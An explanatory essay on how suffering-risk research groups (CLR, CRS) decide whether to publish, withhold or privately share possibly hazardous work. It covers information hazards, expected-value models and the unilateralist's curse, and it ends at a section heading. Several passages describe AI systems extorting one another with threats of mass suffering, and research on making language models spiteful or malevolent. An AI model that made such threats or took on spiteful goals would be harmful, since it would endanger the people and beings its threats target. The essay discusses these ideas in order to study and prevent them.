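# Selective disclosure and publication review at suffering-risk research organisations

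## What do suffering-risk organisations study, and what is an information hazard?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale, relative to expected future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) are two small non-profits that mainly study these risks. Both make work public. CLR also practises selective disclosure, publishing some work, sharing some with chosen people and withholding the rest. Part of the case for this is that some research may pose an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information.

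### What counts as an s-risk

The definition comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk article by Althaus and Gloor, who credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. "Significant" is relative, so an event qualifies only if it adds a good deal to the suffering there would be in the future anyway. Althaus and Gloor include in that baseline only suffering that people could do something about.

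Other writers define s-risks differently. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, requires that the suffering vastly exceed everything that has occurred on Earth so far. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours says in its problem profile, *'S-risks'*, that people often use the term even more narrowly, for outcomes worse than human extinction. The choice of definition affects how likely s-risks look. 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, and potentially far more than Earth has seen, because there may be many more individuals. It guesses that the probability of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low", much lower than that of extinction itself.

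CLR works most on conflict between powerful AI systems. Suppose that two such systems manage resources for rival parties and bargain over something that both want. One has goals that include the welfare of sentient beings, and the other is indifferent to it. The indifferent system can threaten to cause suffering unless it gets its way, and the threat has force because the other system cares. If bargaining fails and the indifferent system carries out the threat, the result is suffering that neither side wanted for its own sake. Althaus and Gloor call this extortion. The suffering could be on a very large scale because a system that controls very large computing resources might create very many minds capable of suffering. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all, as DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction he wrote for CLR.

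Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of CRS, sorts s-risks by cause. Agential s-risks come from actors who do harm on purpose, as in the bargaining case. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other aim, such as production or scientific simulation. Natural s-risks need no agent, and the usual example is the suffering of wild animals. Factory farming is a rough precedent for the incidental type. DiGiovanni cites figures of at least 10 billion land animals killed for meat each year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. An economy can therefore produce suffering on a large scale without anyone aiming at it, though this is only weak evidence about how likely it is to happen on a cosmic scale.

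### How s-risks differ from extinction risks

Most research on the long-term future has concerned existential risk, which Bostrom defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups extinction with futures full of suffering. They give an example of a suffering risk (s-risk) that is not an existential risk in the ordinary sense, in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Humanity has hardly lost its potential, since there are ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, but 10²⁵ lives of misery is still an enormous amount of suffering.

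The practical disagreement is about how valuable it is to make a long future more likely. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering, which is an empirical question, and on how much happiness a person thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering, which is a moral one. People who hold suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, think a large amount is needed. They may therefore prefer to improve the possible futures rather than make a long future more likely.

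This does not commit them to thinking that the future will be bad on balance. Althaus and Gloor consider it plausible that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, perhaps by quite a bit, but they reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them privately. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.) They also urge people who share their values to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction, arguing that both sides gain from compromise. Such compromise takes some care, because measures against one risk may increase another. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher affiliated with Stockholm University and CRS, gives this as one reason for considering suffering and extinction together in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025).

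DiGiovanni bases the case for specialising in s-risks on how bad they would be, how many moral views condemn them, and how few people work on them. He does not rely on their being probable, and concedes that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction.

### The organisations and their funders

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that ran several projects aimed at reducing suffering. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all the work in the first year and there were no expenses; in 2014 the institute spent $28,422. It took its present name in March 2020 and became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. EAF ceased operations in 2025, and its website now directs supporters to CLR. CLR's history therefore includes anything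 the institute or EAF wrote about communication before 2020.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has narrowed its programme over the years, and its *About us* page gives its current focus as harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two streams of research that follow from this focus. In the empirical stream, CLR studies "personas", the characters that language models take on through training, especially malevolent ones. In the conceptual stream, it studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave each of them at least as well off as they would otherwise have been, even if the bargaining breaks down.

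CLR gets its money from individual donors and from institutions including Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker that now calls itself Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. Open Philanthropy's support goes back to the EAF period, and by July 2022 it had given EAF nearly $2.3 million, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* entry. CLR's income is not secure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reports a shortfall that made staff cut the planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and take voluntary pay cuts. Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget, after a year in which an executive director and a research director had left their posts.

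CRS is younger and smaller than CLR. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020, according to its EA Forum (2020) entry. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page describes a think tank with a wider remit than CLR's, covering suffering-focused ethics, how best to reduce suffering, and how AI or expansion into space could lead to very bad outcomes. In a funding appeal, Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) reported a team of seven, many of them part-time, equal to about five full-time staff. Its yearly budget had been around $125,000, and it expected to need at least $200,000 for the following year.

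In September 2022, 80,000 Hours roughly estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on s-risks. The estimate is four years old, but nothing in the organisations' later accounts suggests a large change. In mid-2026 CLR had eight summer fellows, only one of whom was working on safe Pareto improvements, and it described progress on that agenda as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". CLR and CRS also overlap: Baumann sat on CLR's board in 2022 while he was running CRS. An author in this field who wants a private opinion on a sensitive draft therefore has few competent people to ask, and many of them will already know the author.

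### Information hazards

The concept of an information hazard comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways knowledge can do harm. He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out the harm done by false information because it is mostly obvious.

The definition covers only true information, which matters for s-risk research because much of it consists of conjectures about technologies that do not exist yet. If an argument about how AI systems might threaten one another is mistaken, any harm it does comes from the error, and the natural remedy is to correct it in public. Calling the argument an information hazard assumes that it is at least partly right, and the people who apply the label have to judge that before outsiders have seen the argument.

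*What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explanatory post by the research group Convergence Analysis, corrects two other common misreadings of the term. Some people use "information hazard" only for knowledge that hurts the person who has it, but the cases that matter most involve harm to others. Others assume that harm must actually follow, but a hazard is a risk, assessed in advance from the available evidence. In the comments, the post's author adds that the benefits of sharing hazardous information can still outweigh the risk, so calling a text an information hazard doesn't settle what to do about it. Bostrom similarly writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because societies tend to invest too little in finding and sharing knowledge.

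His catalogue runs to some thirty entries, of which four recur in arguments about s-risk research.

A data hazard is a risk posed by specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Whoever obtains the data can use them more or less directly.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without technical details. For example, a capable team of physicists may need only the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, since they can work out the rest. Sometimes learning that someone else has succeeded is enough.

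An attention hazard can arise even when an idea is already known, because drawing attention to the idea makes it come to mind more easily. There are countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to a particularly effective one shortens an adversary's search. Bostrom's example is a public debate about defence against viral attack. Even if every fact in the debate is already in print, an adversary could learn from the debate as a whole that viruses are worth investigating.

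An ideological hazard arises when true information combines with a person's false beliefs or incomplete knowledge and leads them in a harmful direction. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture commands but does not know that it commands readers to drink sea water. If a friend truthfully tells him so, Bob comes to harm because of what he already believed, even though no one meant any harm or gained a new capability. When the danger comes from partial information, Bostrom's remedy may be to provide more information.

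The four types can overlap. Data, idea and attention hazards are distinguished by how the information leads to harm, while an ideological hazard is defined by its effect, so one article could be both an attention hazard and an ideological one. A group that works mainly with arguments, such as CRS, will seldom hold hazardous data like a pathogen sequence, so its concerns will tend to be about ideas, the attention they attract and how readers interpret them.

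### The options between publication and silence

Any step, however informal, at which someone decides what happens to a sensitive text before release is a form of publication review. The decision is rarely a simple yes or no. Bostrom points out that a worried author can choose a safer format or context, or put less effort into a line of research, without trying to suppress anything. The options for an s-risk researcher with a finished idea form a rough scale, and CLR's own reports contain something close to an example of each.

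The author can publish in full, as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did in April 2026 with its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The author can also reframe the work, changing the vocabulary, examples or emphasis but not the substance. On its page, CLR states its mission as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI, a phrase that covers s-risks without naming them. An organisation might choose that phrase because it is plainer, so the wording doesn't prove caution. In general, a reader who sees only the final version of a reframed work cannot tell what the author changed or why.

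An organisation can also publish only part of its work. In 2025 CLR released a memo summarising internal research on what makes an intervention "robust", while much of the research behind CLR's strategy remained non-public. Readers of a summary learn the conclusions and some of the reasoning, but they cannot check the steps it leaves out.

Some documents go only to specific readers. Center on Long-Term Risk staff reported that in 2022 they shared internal documents with individual outside researchers whose work they were relevant to. These readers can examine the whole argument and object to it, but other people will usually not hear the objections and cannot build on the work.

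An author who doesn't want a text to circulate can share ideas only in conversation. CLR held a retreat for 33 participants in October 2022 and more than 150 individual calls and meetings over that year. The review that reports these figures also explains that care in communicating about s-risks limits the organisation's means of outreach. Conversation leaves no text to leak or quote out of context, but later critics have no record to check, and two participants may remember the argument differently.

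Finally, an idea may stay unwritten. CLR's 2022 review mentions that two of its researchers, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo, had many ideas they had not yet written up. The review describes this as a regrettable backlog and does not suggest that anyone had judged the ideas too dangerous to put on paper. But an outsider who finds no paper on a question cannot tell whether the ideas were withheld or are still waiting to be written up.

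## Why do these organisations withhold some of their work?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave the most direct answer in a footnote to its 2022 review. It wrote that it regards "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful", and that much of its research therefore remains unpublished. Salience here means how readily an idea comes to mind. CLR had said the same a year earlier. Its former parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), explained its reasons at more length and worried mainly about what readers might conclude from writing on s-risks. Almost all the written reasons come from these two bodies. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) adds little, and one of its founders has published openly on the subject.

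### The salience argument

CLR does not explain in the review how greater salience would lead to harm. Bostrom's attention hazard comes closest to an explanation, since it covers harm from further discussion of ideas that are already public.

Drawing attention to s-risks is hazardous only if someone would respond by doing harm. That could be a person or an AI system looking for a threat that would move a compassionate opponent, someone who wants others to suffer, or a reader who decides that the future is not worth protecting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Our plans for 2020* (2019) lists hatred and sadism among the possible causes of s-risks. The right precaution depends on which of these people the author has in mind. An author worried about extortion would leave out any analysis of which threats work best, while an author worried about despairing readers could keep the analysis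 and change the framing. CLR does not say which it means, possibly because a precise account of how attention to s-risks leads to harm could itself be hazardous, so outsiders cannot judge whether its caution is proportionate.

As CLR states it, the argument would justify silence about nearly everything CLR does, because any text about s-risks raises their salience. That includes a careful paper, a paper arguing that s-risks are negligible, and the footnote itself. Rewording a text would help only if it removed the topic altogether. CLR can sometimes do that, since a machine-learning paper on how language models behave in a conflict need not mention astronomical suffering.

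CLR evidently does not take the argument literally. In the year of the footnote it ran two introductory fellowships on s-risks, with seven participants each. It also planned to look into talks, podcasts and online content for the effective altruism community, and told donors that without such outreach its own community would probably keep growing as slowly as before. CLR seems to want sympathetic researchers to think about s-risks but to be wary of everyone else. If so, the argument mostly supports circulating work privately, though CLR does not state such a rule in the review.

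Tobias Baumann, the CRS co-founder who sat on CLR's board that year, was less cautious. In 2022 he published *Avoiding the Worst*, a short book that introduces s-risks to effective altruists concerned with the long-term future. In *New book on s-risks*, he said he hoped it would strengthen interest in the topic and lead to more work on it. The PDF is public. He must have thought either that drawing attention to s-risks would do little harm or that gaining new researchers was worth the harm, so even people close to CLR drew different practical conclusions from the worry.

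Salience also does not explain everything missing from CLR's public record. Most of the 2022 research on conflict between AI systems had not reached its intended readers, and CLR explained that much of it was unfinished. In 2019 CLR listed as a mistake that staff were satisfied with internal drafts but produced less written work than planned, even for sharing with peers. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual review and fundraiser 2025* (2025), which mentions no hazard in this context, the non-public research on when to intervene against s-risks served mainly to support CLR's other two programmes. Some of CLR's work therefore goes unpublished for the same reasons as at any small research group.

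### A reader who acts alone

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, describe a much more specific danger. They worry about people who hold three beliefs at once:

- **Future pessimism:** on its present course, the future will probably contain more that is bad than good.
- **Naive unilateralism:** one should always maximise expected value as one sees it oneself, even against common-sense rules and the values of most other people.
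- **Taking ideas seriously:** one should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to act on them.

A person who combines pessimism, unilateralism and a habit of acting on ideas may decide that causing human extinction, or sabotaging efforts to prevent it, would be good. Pessimism makes extinction look like an improvement, and a unilateralist does not treat other people's horror at the idea as a reason to stop. The habit of acting on ideas matters too, because many people hold alarming opinions and do nothing about them. Vollmer and colleagues claim that the combination greatly raises the risk of harm, not that it always leads to harm.

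EAF considered which of the three beliefs it could do something about. It already argued against unilateralism, but expected some people to adopt it anyway. It did not want to discourage people in general from taking ideas seriously, because doing so is central to effective altruism. That left pessimism, which EAF's own writing about suffering might spread by accident. If EAF spread less pessimism, fewer people would end up with all three beliefs.

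Vollmer and colleagues offer little evidence for the assumptions behind this, one of which is that reading about s-risks makes people pessimistic. It need not, and they report that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. But pessimism in their sense is partly a moral judgement. A reader who gives suffering enough weight can accept an optimistic forecast and still think the future bad on balance. An essay on ethics could therefore make readers pessimistic in this sense even if it contains no forecast.

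A text also has to influence what someone does before it can cause harm. Someone already inclined to violence may find a justification elsewhere, and Vollmer and colleagues note that there are already many articles on the theoretical questions, so one more does less harm, though also less good. When they wrote, they knew of no specific case of wrongful aggression. Because such an event would be so rare and so bad, the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, and it also means there are no data for estimating the danger.

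Vollmer and colleagues think that any attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and that it would plausibly increase suffering. Someone who cares only about suffering therefore has a reason to accept the conclusion too, even without thinking that extinction would be bad.

The argument mostly supports changes of wording. The harm comes from a conclusion that readers draw, an ideological hazard in Bostrom's terms, so adding information may work better than withholding it. An author can make that conclusion less likely by writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks or by including the case for optimism. Vollmer and colleagues suggest reconsidering publication only when the dangerous ideas are at the core of a text, for example when it praises efforts to raise the risk of extinction or suggests ways to do so. They also mention sharing texts privately among researchers,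 which EAF had done.

The same reasoning can even favour publishing. In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said it was responsible for ensuring that people who come to prioritise s-risks through its writing also share its commitment against violence. CLR can do this only for people who read its work. If it published nothing about s-risks, people would still find them discussed elsewhere, possibly by less careful authors.

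### Cooperation with people who want a long future

Many effective altruists hope for a very large and flourishing future. If EAF's writing led someone to obstruct their work, that would be a loss by their own values, whatever EAF thought of the result. Vollmer and colleagues therefore call promoting the three beliefs uncooperative. Their general principle is moral cooperation, which means limiting how far one pursues one's own values for the sake of people with other values, in the expectation that everyone gains.

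These organisations think the case for respecting other people's values is very strong, and they cite common-sense rules, Kantian ethics, the philosopher Derek Parfit and decision theory. Their most unusual argument is one that CLR now calls Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason much as we do, then our decision to respect other agents' values makes it more likely that those agents respect ours, even without any communication between us. This argument depends on a disputed view of rational choice, but ordinary give and take among people who meet regularly leads to the same advice.

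CLR had practical reasons to want this exchange. It says that until 2018, people focused on extinction and people focused on s-risks had collaborated little, and that its own work had received less attention as a result. In 2019 EAF wrote its guidelines alongside a matching set by Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Beckstead's guidelines encouraged other authors to take suffering-focused concerns into account.

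People who want a flourishing future have no obvious objection to research on preventing s-risks, but they have reason to object to writing that makes extinction look attractive or treats their views unfairly. More balanced writing would meet both complaints, so the cooperation argument, like the argument about lone readers, mainly supports rewording. CLR went further after feedback from others in effective altruism, deciding to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it says it considered more pressing anyway. Vollmer and colleagues took no position on whether moral advocacy is uncooperative in general, so their version of the argument does not by itself explain that shift.

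The bargain is also hard to reconcile with the salience argument. CLR hoped partly to gain better coverage of s-risks in the most popular effective altruist material, and it planned to keep encouraging other groups to include s-risks in their key content. That would raise the salience of s-risks among a wide readership. Three years later, CLR was calling greater salience potentially harmful. It may have changed its mind or thought this readership safe enough.

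### Threats and distressed readers

The most intuitive way for s-risk research to do harm is by helping someone make threats. CLR does not give this as a reason for withholding work in its 2019 plans or its 2022 review, and Vollmer and colleagues do not mention it. But it would fit with CLR's 2019 statement that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people with their help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. An analysis of when such threats succeed could help people prevent them or make them.

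Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a similar problem in biosecurity. A careless person may be unlikely to think of a dangerous idea but quite able and willing to act on one. Specialists who search for threats will come across more dangerous ideas than other people do, and publishing can pass those ideas on to such people.

There are strong arguments against keeping quiet about the general idea of threatening what others care about. Criminals and governments have always done this, and a superintelligent AI system would work it out unaided and would probably have read whatever was online. Most people would also be unmoved by a threat to harm simulated minds, so an extortionist would usually do better with an ordinary threat. These arguments apply less strongly to withholding detailed results, such as what makes a particular commitment credible, because a person or a less capable system might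 not reach those alone.

CLR does publish work on defences. One example is surrogate goals, a proposal to give an AI system an additional goal so that anyone threatening it will target that goal instead of something that matters. Such a defence is of little use unless the people who build AI systems know about it. Misuse is a more pressing concern for CLR's newer experimental work. In 2025 it reported research on training conditions that may make language models spiteful, including training on games in which one player can gain only at another's expense. A clear result would be a useful warning, but it could also show people how to make a model spiteful. CLR describes this research as "not yet published", which sounds more like a delay than a decision to withhold. If misuse were the worry, CLR could publish the finding and share the training data only with researchers who needed to check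 the result.

Distress to readers has even less to do with withholding. Vivid accounts of extreme suffering can upset people, but neither CLR nor EAF gives this as a reason for secrecy. Vollmer and colleagues advise care with graphic descriptions because these may prompt rash emotional decisions and distort a reader's sense of how likely the outcomes are. This is close to what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, which *Types of information hazards*, an EA Forum post, explains as the risk that a particular way of presenting something will set off undesirable mental states. An author can deal with that by presenting the material differently or warning readers at the start. It is hard to see how concern for readers' feelings could justify withholding, say, a mathematical model of bargaining.

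### Reputation and access

Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that EAF had its own interests at stake. They expected that if people came to associate its community with a wish for extinction, mistrust would shut it out of the most valuable networks and of work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Recruiting and fundraising would suffer too, and if the community became "a despised group", any future work would be impossible. They hoped careful communication would lead to joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people and better access to large donors. CLR also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned the $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy had awarded EAF.

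The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) needs the cooperation of other organisations because it cannot act on most of its findings alone. According to its *2025 Plans*, many promising technical measures against s-risks have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider community of safety researchers. CLR therefore aimed to be known by the end of 2025 as a leader in one relevant area of research. A group in this position has a motive to avoid publishing anything that would make AI companies or other researchers reluctant to work with it.

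*Crying wolf*, a working paper on the Global Priorities Institute's website, describes studies in which people were reluctant to warn about societal risks because they expected to look alarmist if nothing happened. The effect appeared in several groups, including AI researchers and local policymakers, and was stronger when the risk was speculative and when the person was the only one giving a warning. S-risks are speculative and very few people work on them. This gives some reason to expect that sincere researchers in the field will withhold warnings that other people would want to hear, though the studies are not evidence about CLR or EAF in particular.

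Simon Knutsson (2019) thinks he sees a pattern in which some people in effective altruism and existential-risk circles seem to want influence and therefore act in one-sided or opaque ways. He also asked EAF whether Open Philanthropy had tied its grant to the guidelines. He says EAF declined to answer, which doesn't show whether the grant was tied to them.

### Reasons that protect the public and reasons that protect the organisation

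The salience argument, the three-belief argument and the worry about misuse are reasons to protect the public, because even if the author published the text anonymously, an extortionist could use it just as well and a violent reader could draw the same conclusion from it. The concern with reputation and access protects the organisation, since anonymous publication would avoid most of the damage to CLR's reputation. The cooperation argument protects both. Someone who obstructs work on preventing extinction harms other people whoever wrote the text, but EAF can expect favours in return only if others know that it has shown restraint.

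Withholding work to protect CLR can also benefit the public. If CLR's work reduces s-risks, the public loses too when CLR loses access to AI companies. But that benefit depends on how useful CLR is, and its own staff, who chose to work there, judge its usefulness when they decide whether to publish. Someone who doubts that CLR achieves much has little reason to accept secrecy for the sake of its reputation, though they may still find the three-belief argument convincing.

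Risks to the public and risks to a group's reputation also need different remedies. An author has to change a passage that endangers the public or restrict who sees it. When the only danger is to the group's reputation, the author may be tempted to hide a sincere opinion that harms no one else. *Crying wolf* recommends anonymous systems through which experts can give warnings. These would help with the reputational problem but not with hazardous text, and even then anonymity would offer little protection in so small a field.

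Vollmer and colleagues give both kinds of reason. They say that many of their recommendations would be worth following even if other groups did not reciprocate, partly because this would protect the community's reputation and help it attract talent and funding. Both kinds of reason favour the same careful wording, so an outsider cannot tell from the guidelines which mattered more to EAF. This would become clear only in a case where they favoured different choices, such as a text that would embarrass EAF but harm nobody. The guidelines contain no specific rule for that case, although Vollmer and colleagues do ask authors to choose honesty when it conflicts irreconcilably with cooperation.

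## How can the benefits and harms of publishing be weighed?

Suppose a researcher has written a paper on what makes threats between AI systems credible. Developers could use it to build systems that resist threats, but others could use it to make more effective threats. The usual way to compare these effects is to calculate the expected value of publishing, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

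### One decision about one text

Let B be the benefit of publishing an idea that would otherwise stay private, and let H be the expected harm, measured in the same units. H is the chance that someone misuses the paper multiplied by the damage they would do. If nobody else would ever make the idea public, the author should publish when B is larger than H.

Somebody else may do so, however. Call the probability of that p. If it happens, the world ends up with both the benefit and the harm whatever the author does, so the decision matters only in the remaining cases. The expected value of publishing is then

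(1 − p) × (B − H).

A high probability that the information will come out anyway reduces the benefit and the harm of publishing it by the same proportion. This makes the decision less important but doesn't change which option is better, so that probability is a weak reason to publish a harmful text or to withhold a useful one.

Timing can change the answer. If the author publishes now and someone else would have done so in five years, the world has the idea five years sooner. Let b be the benefit of having it early and h the harm of having it early. The full expression is

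(1 − p) × (B − H) + p × (b − h).

In an example with invented numbers, the paper on threats has a benefit of 40 units and a harm of 60, so publishing it causes a net loss of 20 if nobody else would have found the idea. Early publication gives developers time to prepare a defence, a benefit of 10 units, and gives people who make threats a head start, a harm of 2.

| Chance that the idea comes out anyway (p) | Value of publishing if timing does not matter | Value of publishing if early warning helps defenders |
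|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | −20 |
| 50% | −10 | −6 |
| 80% | −4 | +2.4 |
| 100% | 0 | +8 |

Publishing is the better choice only if the timing effect is included and p is above about 71 per cent. If being early mainly helps attackers, the timing effect can instead make it better to withhold a useful text.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the result could help someone make a weapon, but it could also give early warning to people developing defences against such weapons.

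In s-risk research, the effect of publishing early depends on which harm the author fears. The AI systems that could carry out threats on an astronomical scale do not exist yet, so early publication may give developers years to prepare while would-be extortionists have little to use. This only helps if developers read the work and act on it. But a reader persuaded by an essay that human extinction would be good can act today, and it is hard to see who would use the extra years to prepare a defence. The case for early publication is therefore much stronger for technical work on bargaining than for essays that might encourage violence.

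### Where the numbers come from

The probability p needs a time horizon. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 10 per cent in any given year (another invented figure), it is 41 per cent over five years and 65 per cent over ten. The probability also depends on whether other people who have the idea decide to publish it.

Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that uranium fission releases more neutrons than it uses up and could therefore cause an enormous explosion. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. Although he was right about the other scientists, he later decided that he had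 overestimated the German threat and misjudged the value of telling anyone.

B and H are harder to estimate than p. The chance that a given paper leads someone to do something terrible might be one in a thousand or one in a million, which changes H by a factor of a thousand. Believing that s-risks are extremely important does not help much, because if a paper could either prevent or cause suffering on a vast scale, the scale raises both B and H, and the decision still depends on which outcome is more likely.

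The formula also leaves out the harms of secrecy. An EA Forum post, *we summarized the top info hazard articles*, lists several, including slower progress in a closed research culture, workers who cannot see the overall goal, and talented people who avoid a field because it looks empty. A group suffers much of this harm even if the idea comes out later, so a high p does not reduce it the way it reduces the gain from withholding. In the example, withholding at p = 80 per cent gains only 4 units when timing does not matter. If keeping the paper secret does the group 5 units of harm, the group should publish.

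An author can also share a paper with only selected readers. Suppose that sending it to a few AI developers keeps 25 of the 40 units of benefit and causes 10 of the 60 units of harm, because copies sometimes leak. If nobody else would find the idea, this gives a net gain of 15 units, which is better than either publishing or telling no one. The main difficulty is knowing whether the chosen readers account for most of the benefit, since in a young field the useful reader may be someone the author has never heard of.

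Waiting has some value because an author can publish later but cannot take a text back. Suppose that publishing has a benefit of 40 units and a harm that is equally likely to be 20 or 100, and that a competent reviewer could find out which. The author would then publish only if the harm is 20, gaining 20 units half the time, an average of 10. Without review, the best option is to withhold and gain nothing, because the average harm is 60. Review is worthwhile here if the loss from time and delay is less than 10 units and the reviewer can in fact tell the difference.

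### When any one of several groups can publish

So far only one author has had to decide. Often several people or groups have the same idea, and each can release it alone.

In the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy left policy to a security elite without proper public scrutiny, and that undermining that secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether the magazine was right. The case interests them because one party that disagreed was enough to undo the four governments' decision.

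They call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, somebody takes it too often, because the most optimistic judge decides. In their model each actor estimates the true value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N actors has a probability q of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

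1 − (1 − q)^N.

If five groups each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful text safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. With ten groups it is 89 per cent. This can happen even if no group is selfish, reckless or biased. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As a group grows, the average estimate usually gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further above it.

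The curse also affects p. A cautious group among the five faces a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will publish, so its own silence prevents the harm only about two times in five. It may be tempted to publish first, reasoning that the text will come out anyway. If every group reasons like this, they could all publish a text that most of them think is harmful.

The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful in a field as small and closely connected as s-risk research. If all five groups always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would be 20 per cent rather than 67, but consulting another group would not help, because it would be wrong too. The curse also applies only when several parties have the idea. If only one organisation has it, the risk comes from its own staff, as in the HIV example, where most of the scientists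 think publication is too dangerous but one of them mentions the discovery at a conference.

### Remedies, and the same problem in reverse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the expected excess of unilateral action. They describe several ways to do this.

The most obvious approach is for groups with the same idea to share their data and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But they may not know who else has the idea, and groups often still disagree after full discussion. If the idea is an information hazard, telling the other groups may itself be the disclosure in dispute.

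A group can also correct its estimate on its own. It should ask what the text is probably worth if no other group wants to publish it, since its decision matters only in that case. Careful bidders similarly offer less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for cases where both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A real group would have to guess how many others there are and put numbers on values that nobody can measure, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

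The remaining approach is for each member to keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do. The group could follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote. If members cannot communicate, each could act only if they think a majority would approve. In the paper's simulations with five actors, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value.

When any one member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic judge decides. Bostrom and colleagues show that this is the reverse of the same problem, and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each of five reviewers can veto a harmless text and has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 67 per cent. The table compares the rules for five independent judges who are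 wrong 20 per cent of the time in either direction.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful text comes out | Chance that a harmless text is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| One fixed person decides | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 6% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.03% | 67% |

A veto is the right rule if releasing one harmful text is far worse than losing many harmless ones. Someone who believes that a single paper could contribute to astronomical suffering may think this is the case. But a veto may also block research that would have prevented the suffering. Such losses are easy to overlook because few people learn of a harmless paper that never appeared.

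A group that votes on whether to publish must decide who takes part. Limiting the vote to those who can release the text is simple, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this leaves out people who decided long ago that the work was a bad idea and stopped. The remaining voters are likely to be more optimistic. Including everyone the decision would affect seems fairer, but a group cannot consult the public about a secret without revealing it. In s-risk research the realistic electorate is a few dozen people, nearly all of whom have chosen to work in the field.

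Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. But they accept that more conformity can make matters worse where something else already discourages people from acting alone. This could apply to s-risk researchers, who may already be publishing less than they should if they share the reluctance to warn that *Crying wolf* describes.

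### Do people judge the harm accurately?

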